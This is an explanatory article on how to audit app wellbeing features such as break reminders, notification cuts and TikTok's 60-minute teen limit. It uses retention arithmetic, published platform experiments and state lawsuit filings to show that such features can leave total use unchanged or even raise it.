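# Do break reminders and time limits reduce use? How to audit wellbeing features for retention incentives

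## How a feature meant to reduce use can increase it

Wellbeing features are functions that companies build into apps, phones and chatbots and present as ways to help people control or reduce their use. The most familiar is the break reminder, a message that suggests stopping for a while after a stretch of use. It can reduce use by prompting people to stop, but it can also keep them as users for longer. Someone who takes the break, and likes the app better for suggesting it, may still be opening the app a year later when they would otherwise have deleted it. Which effect is larger depends on the feature, and the result one finds depends a good deal on what one measures and for how long.

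Time limits set an amount of daily use after which the product warns the user, asks for a passcode or locks. Usage dashboards only show how much time a person has spent. Quieter notifications are fewer or better-timed alerts. *Apps may keep giving us tools to break our addiction to them* (Schenck, 2026) mentions several current features, including Instagram's Take a Break, Google's Digital Wellbeing tools for Android and the new Pause Point on Pixel 11 phones. These features differ in friction, the effort or delay they add before a person can continue. A dashboard adds none, and a limit that locks the app adds a lot. They also differ in their default, the setting that applies unless the user changes it. An opt-in feature is off by default, so it has no effect on people who never find it.

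An app can send fewer notifications and still get more visits from them. Meta (2022) described a system that sent fewer notifications to very active Instagram users, who would probably see the content anyway. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later system that demotes repetitive notifications. This system significantly cut the daily number of notifications and raised the click-through rate, the share of notifications that people tap. Those two results do not settle whether people opened Instagram less. For example, if the number of notifications falls by 30% and the click-through rate rises by half, visits from notifications rise by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05).

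### Why the companies have mixed motives

A company that sells advertising can show more of it to people who stay longer. Meta (2025) told investors that better recommendations had led to 5% more time spent on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 10% more on Threads. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) lists its "ability to retain or increase users and engagement levels" among the factors that could make its forecasts wrong, along with its reliance on advertising revenue. A subscriber, by contrast, pays the same fee whether they open the product twice a month or every evening, so minutes matter to the company mainly as a sign of who will renew. Longer chatbot sessions also raise the company's computing costs. A subscription business can therefore accept shorter visits, provided that people keep subscribing.

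Companies also have commercial reasons to want less use, or at least to be seen offering it. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, asked specialists from large platforms why companies promote higher-quality content even when it reduces clicks. Apart from keeping users, the reasons included advertisers, regulators, app stores, the media and ethics. The same reasons plausibly apply to wellbeing features. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing for US investors, lists laws that restrict services to minors as a threat to the company's advertising business, and mentions Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s. According to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026), Meta's profit for July to September 2026 was almost 50% below what investors expected,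 after an $18 billion settlement with nearly all US states and a $25 billion ruling in New Mexico. A company facing penalties this large may be willing to lose a few minutes of use a day.

### Effect, incentive and intent

People tend to confuse three questions about a wellbeing feature: what it does to use (its effect), what the company gains or loses by it (the incentive), and what the staff who built it meant it to do (their intent).

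In Facebook's results for the end of 2017, Mark Zuckerberg made a claim about intent, a claim about effect and a forecast about the incentive (Facebook, 2018). He wrote that the company wanted its product to be "good for people's well-being and for society", that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had cut time on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day, and that "our community and business will be stronger over the long term". Showing fewer viral videos was a change to the feed and not a wellbeing feature in the strict sense, but companies make the same kinds of claims for reminders and limits.

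Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Checking the 50 million hours would require comparing people who got the changes with similar people who did not, because total time on a product also changes with the season, the news and the competition. The forecast can be checked against accounts, revenue per user and the targets the company gives its teams. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that executives told investors they saw more chances to make money even if people spent less time on Facebook. It also reported that the number of daily users in the United States and Canada had fallen for the first time. Neither fact is evidence of what Zuckerberg privately wanted. Establishing that would require memos, messages and testimony, especially a record of what staff did after they saw the results.

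A feature's effect on use can differ from what its designers intended. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a bug in a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave people very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and the advertisements looked good by comparison. Similarly, a team that sincerely wanted people to leave an app more often could build a reminder that keeps them on it, and a reminder that staff designed cynically, for the press, could still cut use. An auditor therefore needs usage data to establish a feature's effect and separate evidence, such as internal memos, to establish what its designers intended.

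### The arithmetic of total time

For the effect, the quantity that matters most is total time: all the minutes of use per person in a test group over a stated period, with a zero for everyone who has left. It breaks down into four parts:

total time = share still active × active days × sessions per day × minutes per session

A session is one continuous stretch of use, from opening the product to leaving it. Retention is the share of people still active after a stated period. The other terms are averages: active days per person still active, sessions per active day, and minutes per session. The formula is true by definition, so it makes no prediction. It helps show where a change occurred and what a report on only one term leaves out.

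A break reminder acts directly on session length, but people can compensate by opening the app more often. Suppose someone opens an app six times a day for ten minutes each time, or 60 minutes in all. If a reminder cuts each session to eight minutes but the person now opens the app seven times, daily use falls to 56 minutes. Sessions are 20% shorter, but daily time is only about 7% lower.

Kohavi and colleagues used a similar breakdown to resolve the puzzle at Bing. They split monthly searches into users, sessions per user and searches per session. They concluded that the company should try to raise sessions per user, since satisfied people come back, but that searches per session could well go down. This is sensible for a search engine, because a short session often means the user found an answer quickly. It also means a company can have ordinary business reasons to want shorter visits,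 if people visit more often.

The term most likely to mislead is the share still active, since it changes slowly and compounds. Take an invented app. Without a reminder, people who use it spend 60 minutes a day on it, and 90% of them stay from each month to the next. With a reminder they spend 54 minutes a day, and 93% stay. Assume 30-day months, no one who leaves and returns, and daily use that never changes among those who stay. Both groups start with everyone active. In month *n* the average per person who started, in minutes a day, is then

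without the reminder: 60 × 0.90^(n−1)

with the reminder: 54 × 0.93^(n−1)

In month one that gives 60 against 54, a cut of 10%. Over three months the sums are 60 + 54 + 48.6 = 162.6 and 54 + 50.2 + 46.7 = 150.9, so the cut has shrunk to about 7%. In month four the groups are nearly level (43.7 and 43.4), and in month five the reminder group is ahead (39.4 and 40.4). Converted into hours per person who started, the year looks like this:

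| Month | Still active, no reminder | Still active, reminder | Hours that month, no reminder | Hours that month, reminder | Hours so far, no reminder | Hours so far, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 30.0 | 27.0 | 30.0 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 81.0% | 86.5% | 24.3 | 23.4 | 81.3 | 75.5 |
| 5 | 65.6% | 74.8% | 19.7 | 20.2 | 122.9 | 117.4 |
| 8 | 47.8% | 60.2% | 14.3 | 16.2 | 170.9 | 169.9 |
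| 9 | 43.0% | 56.0% | 12.9 | 15.1 | 183.8 | 185.0 |
| 12 | 31.4% | 45.0% | 9.4 | 12.2 | 215.3 | 224.3 |

Cumulative use in the reminder group passes the other group's in month nine. Summing the geometric series over twelve months gives 60 × (1 − 0.90^12) ÷ 0.10 = 430.5 without the reminder and 54 × (1 − 0.93^12) ÷ 0.07 = 448.5 with it. Multiplying by 30 days and dividing by 60 minutes converts these to the 215.3 and 224.3 hours in the table, so the reminder raises the year's use by about 4%.

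Throughout this period, people who are still using the app with the reminder spend 10% less time on it each day. In month twelve, a company could truthfully announce that current users with the reminder use the app 10% less. But use in that month is 29% higher per person who started, entirely because some people who would otherwise have quit are still using the app. That isn't necessarily bad for them, since some may be glad to have found a tolerable way to stay.

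The result depends on the three extra points of retention, which is a generous assumption. If the reminder raised monthly retention only from 90% to 90.5%, the year's total use would be nearly 8% lower than without it. The break-even point is a little over 92%, so a gain of just over two points is enough to cancel a 10% cut in daily use. Nobody can tell from minutes per day whether retention has risen that much.

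### How often short tests get the direction wrong

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants mostly agreed that a product change seldom moves a measure one way in the short run and the other way in the long run. They also thought that published work exaggerates such reversals because they make better stories. Netflix researchers looked back over 200 tests and found that launch decisions made at two weeks would have matched those made at two months in 95% of cases.

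That is a real reason to doubt any account of reminders that backfire, but it has a limit. In the invented example, the reminder group is behind at two weeks and still behind at two months, so a check like Netflix's would count the short test as correct. Most industry tests last two weeks or less, and retention is the kind of measure that Sigerson and colleagues single out as slow. On social media, when a change in content ranking affects the number of daily users, the effect can take around a month to reach half its final size. If it builds at a steady exponential rate, a two-week test would measure less than a third of it.

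Several of the known exceptions involve a company giving up some immediate use for a better product. YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style; watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Facebook did roughly the opposite to a random group of users by removing some of the quality terms from their feed ranking. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Facebook's year-long test of fewer notifications also fits this pattern. A break reminder similarly gives up minutes now for what may be a better experience, so it is worth checking whether use eventually rises, though only measurement can show whether it does.

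### Routes by which a feature could keep people

If a wellbeing feature does retain users, there are several ways it might happen. For now they are hypotheses for the cases to test.

A break reminder may make people feel less annoyed or guilty about using an app. Someone who regularly loses an evening to an app has a motive to delete it, and a reminder that gets them to stop at ten o'clock weakens that motive. Over time, the share of people still using the app should therefore become higher than it would be without the reminder, with the largest difference among heavy users.

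A break may renew a user's desire to play or scroll. An hour away from a game or a feed gives boredom time to wear off and new material time to accumulate. Research on enforced breaks in gambling and video games is relevant here. The effect would show up quickly, as more sessions later the same day or a longer session right after the break.

The feature may also win trust from people other than the user. A parent who sees a time limit may let a child keep the app, a journalist may write a kinder article, and a regulator may decide that a ban is unnecessary. This route is the hardest to test. If a limit helps persuade a legislature not to ban an app, people without the limit keep the app too, so comparing them with people who have the limit will miss the gain. Evidence would have to come from surveys of parents, internal planning documents and the history of particular laws.

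Then there is the possibility that a feature does next to nothing, because hardly anyone uses it or because everyone taps past it.

### Measures and tests

A randomised experiment assigns users by chance to get a feature or go without it, so that later differences between the groups can be credited to the feature. For example, a company gives a randomly chosen half of its new users a reminder after 20 minutes. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in a standard textbook on online experiments, list A/B test, split test and field experiment as other names for this design. Random assignment matters because people who seek out a time limit are unusual. They may be heavier users than the rest, or more determined to cut down, so comparing them with everyone else would confuse the effect of the limit with these existing differences.

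A feature's adoption rate is the share of all eligible users who have it switched on. This can be tiny. In *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less than hoped*, Stanciuc (2026) reports adoption by 1.8% of teenagers, based on documents in a trial against Meta. The keep rate is the share of those who switched a feature on who leave it on. If 2,000 of 100,000 users switch on a limit and 1,600 leave it on, only 1.6% of users have a limit, but the keep rate of 80% makes the feature sound successful.

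The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference between everyone offered a feature and everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. If 2% of the people offered an opt-in limit switch it on, and each of them cuts their use by 20 minutes a day, the average reduction across everyone offered it is 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds, a day. The 20-minute figure is useful to a person deciding whether to use the limit, and the 24-second figure to a regulator assessing whether offering limits will change how much a population uses an app. Both figures can overstate the gain if there is substitution, meaning that time saved in one product moves to another product, device, account or function, as when someone shut out of an app on their phone opens it on a laptop.

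A holdout is a random group of users that a company leaves without a feature long after launch so that it can measure slow effects. For example, 1% of users might go without the reminder for a year. Cunningham and colleagues say that tests before launch usually last one to two weeks, while teams usually measure their work against a holdout over six to twelve months. The length matters for the invented app, where cumulative use with the reminder is still 3% lower at six months but 4% higher at twelve.

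Finally, a guardrail metric is a measure, often of use or revenue, that a product change must not worsen beyond a set amount. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) explain how Spotify uses guardrails, with the example of a change meant to increase music listening that has minutes of podcast listening as its guardrail. The test starts from the assumption that podcast minutes have dropped by the full tolerated amount, and the change passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. This is a sensible precaution for most changes to an app, but it can block a wellbeing feature that works. If the guardrail were total minutes with a tolerance of 1%, the invented reminder, which cuts use by 10% in its first weeks, would fail and not be released, while a reminder that everyone ignores would pass, given enough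 users in the test. A company that applied this rule to all its launches would end up offering mostly wellbeing features that do little in the short run, even if no one on its staff intended that.

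## Facebook's year-long test of fewer notifications

A guardrail on use, checked after two weeks, would have stopped one Facebook experiment before its main result appeared. Five data scientists at Meta, Facebook's parent company, described the experiment in a 2022 post, *Notifications: why less is more*. Facebook sent a random group of users only a few notifications, chosen for relevance, while a comparison group got the usual number. At first, the group with fewer notifications was more satisfied but used Facebook less. The team suspected that the drop in use might not last and kept the test running. After a year, that group was using Facebook more than the comparison group.

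### What the team reported

The team surveyed people on how they rated notifications and could predict the rating a new one would get. In the passages that a blogger quotes in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), the data scientists suggest sending only the most relevant notifications, such as those with a predicted rating of five out of five. They attribute the recovery to "high organic usage", meaning visits that people make without a prompt, and argue that people gradually came to open the app more often on their own because they were disrupted less.

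The quoted passages give the direction and rough timing of each change, but not the number of users, the size of the early loss or later gain, or a margin of error. The gain could therefore be a fraction of a percent or several percent. The caption on the team's chart refers to "visitation", which suggests that visits rose, but visits can rise while total time falls. Sigerson and colleagues, who include two Meta employees, write that time spent declined at first and had increased relative to the comparison group after a year. That makes it more likely that total time rose too, though they cite the original post and add no data of their own.

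### Why a short test would have given the opposite answer

A notification can bring someone back to an app within minutes, so sending fewer of them removes some visits immediately. The habit of opening the app unprompted takes much longer to change, so any visits that replace the lost ones come slowly.

Suppose people open an app ten times a day, three times because of a notification and seven times unprompted. The company then cuts notifications so that they cause only one visit a day. Unprompted visits climb from 7 towards 9.5, closing half the remaining gap every two months. After two weeks, people make 8.4 visits a day, 16% fewer than before. They pass ten visits in the fifth month and reach about 10.5 after a year. Over the whole year, they make about 1% fewer visits than they would have with the old notifications, because the early losses outweigh the later gains. The Facebook team's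 words fit a finding that use was higher after a year better than a finding that total use over the year was higher.

Besides habit, part of Facebook's recovery may have come from people who kept their notifications on and still paid attention to them. People who get too many notifications may turn them off, leaving the company with one less way to reach them. Meta gave this as a risk in its 2025 account of Instagram's notifications, and its *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists the chance that a person will turn off push notifications (alerts sent to the phone) among the things Facebook predicts. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) reports a test on real users in which raising the cap on notifications, without filtering them, slightly increased the number of daily users. The share of people whom notifications could still reach drifted down, but not by a statistically significant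 amount. Separately counting the visits that begin with a tap on a notification would show how large that part of the recovery was.

Advertising offers a reversal with published figures. *Early Detection of Long Term Evaluation Criteria in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019) describes a test at Perion, an advertising technology company, of display advertisements on a search homepage. Each group had nearly 100,000 users. Revenue per user, added up from the start of the test, was as follows:

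| | 14 days | 28 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the advertisements | $0.278 | $0.397 | $0.483 | $0.538 |
| Without them | $0.272 | $0.394 | $0.488 | $0.549 |
| Difference | +2.2% | +0.8% | −1.0% | −2.0% |

The advertisements made money at first, but more people left. These running totals include the early gains, so they understate the later loss. Between day 28 and day 90, the group with advertisements brought in 14.1 cents per user, 9% less than the 15.5 cents from the group without them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) reports a similar finding at Google, which cut the number of search advertisements on phones by about half over two years. Both users and the business benefited.

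Facebook's result may not apply to other apps. Pinterest tested badges, the small markers on an app's icon that signal something new, for more than a year. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. The effect shrank but never reversed, so a prompt can keep bringing people back. Facebook's result may depend on how many notifications it was sending and how poor the worst of them were.

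### How a holdout works and what can spoil it

Facebook could see the recovery because it kept the same people in the same groups for a year. The users who still got the usual number of notifications acted as a holdout for that one feature, so the effects of seasons, news events and most changes to the app largely cancelled out of the comparison. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes a platform-wide holdout, in which a group goes without all the changes under test. That design measures the combined effect of the changes, so it could not have isolated the effect of notifications.

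Even a clean comparison does not show whether people's habits have changed. Hohnhold and colleagues describe two ways to find out. One is to give both groups the same version when the test ends. If Facebook had returned everyone to the ordinary volume of notifications, and the people who had received fewer still opened the app more often, the difference would have come from what they learned during the year. The other is to draw a new group each day from people used to the ordinary volume and send them few notifications for that day only. The new group and the long-running group then get the same treatment that day, so a gap between them measures the change in habits while the test is still running.

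Long tests also go wrong in ways that short ones mostly avoid. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) discusses several, including survivorship bias, which arises when an analysis covers only the people who stayed. Suppose 100 people use an app, half for 60 minutes a day and half for 10, an average of 35. If frequent notifications drive away 20 of the light users, the average among those remaining rises to about 41 minutes, although total use falls from 3,500 minutes a day to 3,300. An analyst who dropped the leavers would wrongly conclude that notifications increase use. Counting the leavers as zero minutes avoids the error.

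Selection at the start is a related problem. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) describes an experiment in which Twitter randomised only people who had standard push notifications on. The outcome was total minutes, which is the right measure for this question, but the sample left out anyone who had already switched notifications off because earlier ones annoyed them.

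Other product changes are harder to deal with because they can alter what the test compares, even though they reach both groups. If Facebook added features during the year and each brought its own notifications, the ordinary volume would have grown, widening the gap between "few" and "ordinary". The group with few notifications might then have done better in the comparison partly because everyone else's experience got worse. Sigerson and colleagues also point out that recommendation systems keep learning during an experiment. If a system learns from both groups, what it learns from one can affect what it recommends to the other.

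People can also switch between groups. Dmitriev and colleagues discuss the stability of cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser. Someone who clears their cookies may be treated as a new person and put in the other group. Requiring a login reduces this problem, but a person with two accounts, or a family sharing a tablet, can still see both versions. This usually makes the groups look more alike than they otherwise would.

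Friends also affect each other's use. Someone who gets fewer notifications may reply to a friend's post a day later, so the friend, who may be in the comparison group, has less reason to return that evening. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about tests of chronological feeds, which measured the effect on viewers but not on the people whose posts they saw. If Facebook cut notifications for everyone, use could therefore end up lower than the experiment suggested.

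### Instagram's choice of which notifications to send

Instagram took a different approach in 2022, when it cut notifications to very active users. The cut applied to a daily notification that lists new stories (short-lived posts) to view. Instagram's older model predicted how likely a person was to tap the notification, which favoured people who used the app a lot. The new model estimates how much the notification changes behaviour:

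value of sending = chance of being active if sent − chance of being active if not sent

Instagram ran an experiment to estimate the difference a notification makes, since it couldn't observe the same person both receiving and not receiving it. It randomly dropped half of the eligible notifications and trained a neural network on the results. It then sent only the notifications with the highest estimated value.

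In a hypothetical example, Ana has a 95% chance of opening Instagram today without the notification and 96% with it, and she taps it 40% of the time. Ben has a 30% chance without it and 38% with it, and he taps it 12% of the time. The old model gives priority to Ana because she taps more often, while the new one gives priority to Ben because the notification raises his chance of opening the app by eight percentage points and hers by one.

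Meta reported that notification volume fell "substantially" compared with the old model, with no decline in engagement. It didn't give figures for either or say how long the test ran. Very active people benefited from fewer interruptions, but the system removed the notifications that made the least difference to whether people used Instagram and kept those most likely to bring in someone who would otherwise have stayed away. The number of notifications is therefore a poor measure of how hard a company is trying to bring people back.

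Facebook's experiment also suggests a weakness in this method. Instagram trained its model on the effects of dropping individual notifications. If a notification brings Ben in today but makes him a little more likely to mute the app next month, the model could count the visit but not the higher chance of muting. Meta's 2025 account of Instagram's less repetitive notifications doesn't report how they affected use over months.

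### From fewer notifications to reminders to stop

Facebook's result does not show that break reminders increase use. Sending fewer notifications removes an irritation because it reduces interruptions for people who are doing something else. A break reminder may add an irritation because it interrupts people who are already using the app and prompts them to leave.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a closer test on one of China's largest short-video apps. In a 2022 campaign, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the app made these videos more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. in the feeds of a randomly chosen 10% of users. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed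 higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute the increase in use to the recommendation system. The reminders showed celebrity videos to people who had seldom been offered them, many of these people liked them, and the system then recommended more. A plain text message with a button for closing the app would give the system much less information about what people like. Comparing the sleep videos with clips of the same celebrities talking about something else would help show whether the request to sleep had any effect of its own.

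The size of the effect calls for some caution. Only 18.5% of the users assigned to the campaign received a reminder, against 2.3% of the others. If the 14.75% is an average over everyone assigned, as the study's main method implies, the additional people who saw a reminder because of the campaign must have increased their late-night use by an amount equal to about 90% of the overall average. They were probably already heavier night-time users, so the rise relative to their own habits would be smaller. That is still a large effect for one boosted showing of a video under thirty seconds long. The experiment does show that use can rise when people are shown a sincere-looking request to stop, and that the increase can begin within days.

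### Better product or unwanted use

The Facebook team openly presented its result as good for both users and the company, and there is a serious case for that view. If an app sends people fewer notifications and they then choose to open it more often, the extra visits may be more voluntary than the ones they replaced. People also return more often to a library that has improved its collection, and nobody thinks the library has tricked them. On this view, the rise in use is evidence that the product got better.

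The satisfaction result only partly supports this, because the survey that guided the experiment asked about notifications, and people can approve of every notification and still regret the time they then spent on Facebook. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg's observation that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. An auditor therefore cannot determine from use alone which visits people wanted.

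Asking people directly would help, if the questions are narrow. Cunningham and colleagues found that general satisfaction with a platform rarely moves enough for an experiment to detect, and in 2018 a Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in wellbeing between those who got a large change to the feed and those held out from it for six months. It would be better to ask random members of both groups, just after a session, how much of that time they would rather have spent on something else. If daily use rises from 50 to 55 minutes while the unwanted share falls from 30% to 25%, unwanted time falls from 15 minutes to just under 14, which is a real improvement even though use has grown. If the share stays at 30%, unwanted time rises to 16.5 minutes.

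Facebook could check those answers against behaviour. It could ask people in both groups how long they plan to use the app the next day, then measure how far they overshoot. It could look at whether the extra minutes go to messages with friends at lunchtime or to suggested videos at two in the morning. It could also let people use each version for a few months, show them how much time they spent under each, and then let them choose one.

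## TikTok's 60-minute limit for teenagers

In March 2023, TikTok announced a limit of 60 minutes a day for every account belonging to someone under 18. Teenagers who reached the limit would have to enter a passcode to keep watching. In *New features for teens and families on TikTok*, Keenan (2023), the company's head of trust and safety, described this as making "an active decision" to spend more time.

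Teenagers who opted out of the limit and then spent more than 100 minutes on TikTok in a day would see a prompt to set their own limit. Every teenage account would also get a weekly summary of its screen time. Parents who linked their account to their child's through a tool called Family Pairing could set a different limit for each day of the week.

The rules were stricter for children under 13, who have a separate version of the app. A parent or guardian had to enter the passcode, which added only 30 minutes. Teenagers could enter it themselves. This weakness was obvious at launch. Chapman's (2023) report for the Associated Press, *TikTok is installing a 1-hour time limit for children and teens*, had a headline that ended "many can still just keep watching".

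TikTok turned the limit on by default for nearly everyone it knew to be under 18, so teenagers did not have to find it themselves. By comparison, only 1.8% of teenagers had adopted Instagram's optional Take a Break reminder. TikTok users can still raise the limit to two hours or switch it off, according to the Hawai‘i Attorney General's *Complaint; Summons* (2025), which opened one of several state lawsuits against the company.

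The limit also depends on TikTok knowing that a user is a teenager, and TikTok relies on the age people enter themselves. The Hawai‘i Attorney General cites an internal document from April 2023 showing that TikTok had let more than 96 million US users onto the app without a birthdate. Any teenagers among them, and any who had entered a false year of birth, presumably never saw the limit. It therefore probably has a smaller effect across all teenagers on TikTok than across the accounts TikTok classes as teenage.

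### What TikTok said publicly

The only figure about results in Keenan's post comes from an earlier prompt, not the new 60-minute limit. In 2022, TikTok started prompting teenagers to switch on its screen time tools, and tests found that this increased use of the tools by 234%. The figure measures how many people used the tools, or how often, not how much time they spent in the app.

A 234% increase means that use of the tools rose to 3.34 times its previous level, which could still be very low. If it rose from 1% of teenagers to 3.34%, and each user spent 20 fewer minutes a day on TikTok, the average teenager's daily time on the app would have fallen by only 28 seconds. Keenan gave neither the starting level nor any change in minutes.

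A month later, TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, said in a TED talk that the company's "goal is not to optimize and maximize time spent". This claim about intent is compatible with a limit that has no effect, since a company can decline to maximise teenagers' time without wanting to reduce it. It is harder to reconcile with an internal guide to TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which gives retention and time spent as the two measures the company chose to optimise. The Hawai‘i Attorney General quotes the guide from a New York Times report.

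### How the test became public

TikTok had measured how the limit affected minutes of use, but outsiders learned the result only by accident. In October 2024, Kentucky and 13 other jurisdictions sued the company after an investigation of more than two years. The jurisdictions had agreed to keep TikTok's internal documents confidential, so they blacked out the passages that drew on them. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes how reporters at Kentucky Public Radio revealed about 30 pages of Kentucky's redacted material by copying the blacked-out text and pasting it elsewhere. A judge sealed the whole filing the day after Kentucky submitted it. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has since posted a copy of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024) on its website.

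In an experiment with the 60-minute prompts, teenagers' average time on TikTok fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, according to extracts from the filing published by Louisville Public Media (2024). The Hawai‘i Attorney General dates this experiment to March 2023, the month of the announcement, but blacks out the minutes. Keenan may or may not have known the result when he wrote his post, which matters for judging intent.

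The extracts mix TikTok's own words with the state's description of the company's documents. The table separates the two, using accounts by Allyn and colleagues, Louisville Public Media and ABC News. The ABC News account, *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, is an Associated Press report whose writers saw the unredacted filing.

| Subject | Words quoted from TikTok | What rests on Kentucky's description |
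|---|---|---|
| How TikTok judged success | "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage" | This was the first of three measures, and none of the three was a reduction in teenagers' time |
| What would follow a large fall in use | "revisit the design" | TikTok planned to do this if use fell by more than 10% |
| Condition for approval | "core metrics" | An executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved the limit only if its effect on these was minimal |
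| Purpose of the time tools | "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent" | A project manager's remark reflects the company's aim |
| Result of the test | None | Use fell from 108.5 to about 107 minutes, and TikTok did not then try to make the limit more effective |

TikTok disputes Kentucky's interpretation of this material. Its spokesman, Alex Haurek, said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He also criticised news organisations for publishing material under a court seal, and listed default screen time limits among the company's "robust safeguards". His statement included no other figure for the limit's effect.

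No court has yet decided whether Kentucky's account is right. TikTok denies liability and asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on the grounds that US law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The Scott Circuit Court rejected that request on 20 February 2026 in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026). A judge has to assume at this stage that the facts in a complaint are true, so the ruling lets the claims proceed but doesn't confirm any of the figures. One claim is that TikTok misled people about its screen time tools, so the two sides will probably argue over the full report of the experiment. A later section covers a request that TikTok adopt Meta's limits.

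### Reading the result

A fall from 108.5 to 107 minutes is about 1.4%. If "about 107" means anything from 106.5 to 107.5, the true fall was between one and two minutes, or roughly 0.9% to 1.8%. The average teenager in the test still watched for about 107 minutes a day, more than the 100 minutes at which TikTok said it would prompt teenagers who had opted out.

If the limit had been impossible to pass, average viewing time would have fallen by at least 48.5 minutes, to 60 or less. The actual reduction was about 3% of that. This is a harsh standard for a feature that TikTok openly described as leaving the decision to the teenager, but a fair one because parents heard it called a "limit".

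The small average reduction could conceal larger effects on a few people. If 5% of teenagers cut their use by half an hour and the rest changed nothing, the average would also fall by 1.5 minutes. A parent might think a one-in-twenty chance of a half-hour reduction worthwhile, especially since the limit is free. It would help to know how many teenagers reached the prompt, how many entered the code at once, how many stopped for the day, and how many had switched the limit off by the end of the test. Those counts would show whether the limit had little effect because of the passcode or because teenagers could easily opt out.

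The published accounts also omit details of the experiment such as its length, the number of users and the margin of error. (The section on audits shows how many people a test needs to detect a fall of 1.5 minutes.) Allyn and colleagues describe 108.5 minutes as the level "beforehand", while Louisville Public Media and ABC News call the test an experiment. If TikTok compared the same teenagers before and after, school terms or a popular new trend could have changed the average by more than the limit did.

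It is also unclear whether the average counts people who stopped using TikTok as zero, which could change the conclusion. In the invented app from the first section, raising monthly retention by about 0.3 of a percentage point would cancel a 1.4% cut in use over a year. A limit this weak would increase total use if it made even a few more teenagers, or their parents, comfortable with keeping the app.

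There is some evidence that TikTok staff had in mind that screen time tools could keep people on the app. The Hawai‘i Attorney General quotes a chat message in which an employee discussing the tools wrote that the goal was to "contribute to DAU and retention" (DAU is the number of daily active users). One employee's message does not establish company policy or show that retention rose.

TikTok also brings up the limit when people try to leave. Someone deleting an account has to choose a reason, and one option is "I'm on TikTok too much". According to the Hawai‘i Attorney General, anyone who picks it gets a reminder that they can set a limit on their watch time. Some of them may want this, since a person can reasonably prefer half an hour of TikTok to none. But keeping them on TikTok increases total use, because they would have spent no time there after deleting their accounts. If 100 people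 were about to delete their accounts and 20 stayed with a 60-minute limit, those 20 could spend up to 1,200 minutes a day on TikTok between them instead of none, even if none of them ever exceeded the limit.

### A ceiling on how well the limit could work

The alleged 10% threshold is better evidence of TikTok's incentive than the test result is. Ten per cent of 108.5 minutes is just under 11 minutes, so average use could have fallen to about 98 minutes, still 38 minutes above the limit, before TikTok reconsidered the design. Holding every teenager to 60 minutes would have cut average use by more than four times the threshold.

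Outsiders usually have to infer a company's incentive from its business model. TikTok sells advertising, which "encourages optimization for time spent in the app", according to an internal document that the Hawai‘i Attorney General quotes. Unlike the business model, a threshold shows how much of that time the company would give up for teenagers' wellbeing, because it is the company's own figure for the loss of time at which a successful feature becomes a problem.

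The Hawai‘i Attorney General cites an estimate that users under 18 brought in 35% of TikTok's US advertising revenue in 2022. If revenue is proportional to viewing time, a 10% cut in teenagers' use would cost TikTok about 3.5% of its US advertising revenue, and the cut that TikTok measured would cost about 0.5%.

The threshold also applied in only one direction. Kentucky describes a plan for what to do if the limit reduced use too much, but none for the case where it reduced use too little. A team trying to help teenagers watch less would want the second kind of plan at least as much as the first. Similarly, if TikTok measured success by public trust and media coverage rather than minutes watched, a limit with no effect on use could still count as a complete success.

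The phrase "revisit the design" also allows more innocent readings, since "revisit" could mean "investigate". Companies routinely set guardrails on use, as Spotify does for podcast listening, and a sudden large fall can mean that something has broken. A fall of more than 10% might have meant that the app was locking people out by mistake, or that teenagers were moving to accounts with a false age, where they would have fewer protections. Settling this would require the rest of the planning document, particularly any list of what staff were to check.

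One phrase in Kentucky's filing counts slightly in TikTok's favour. It describes the fall as "far less than the amount TikTok expected and had approved as acceptable". If staff expected a larger fall and had permission for one, it is hard to argue that they designed the limit to do nothing. Their response to the result is then more important evidence. According to Kentucky, they saw that the limit had achieved much less than they had forecast and left it unchanged, although they could have made it several times more effective without reaching the threshold.

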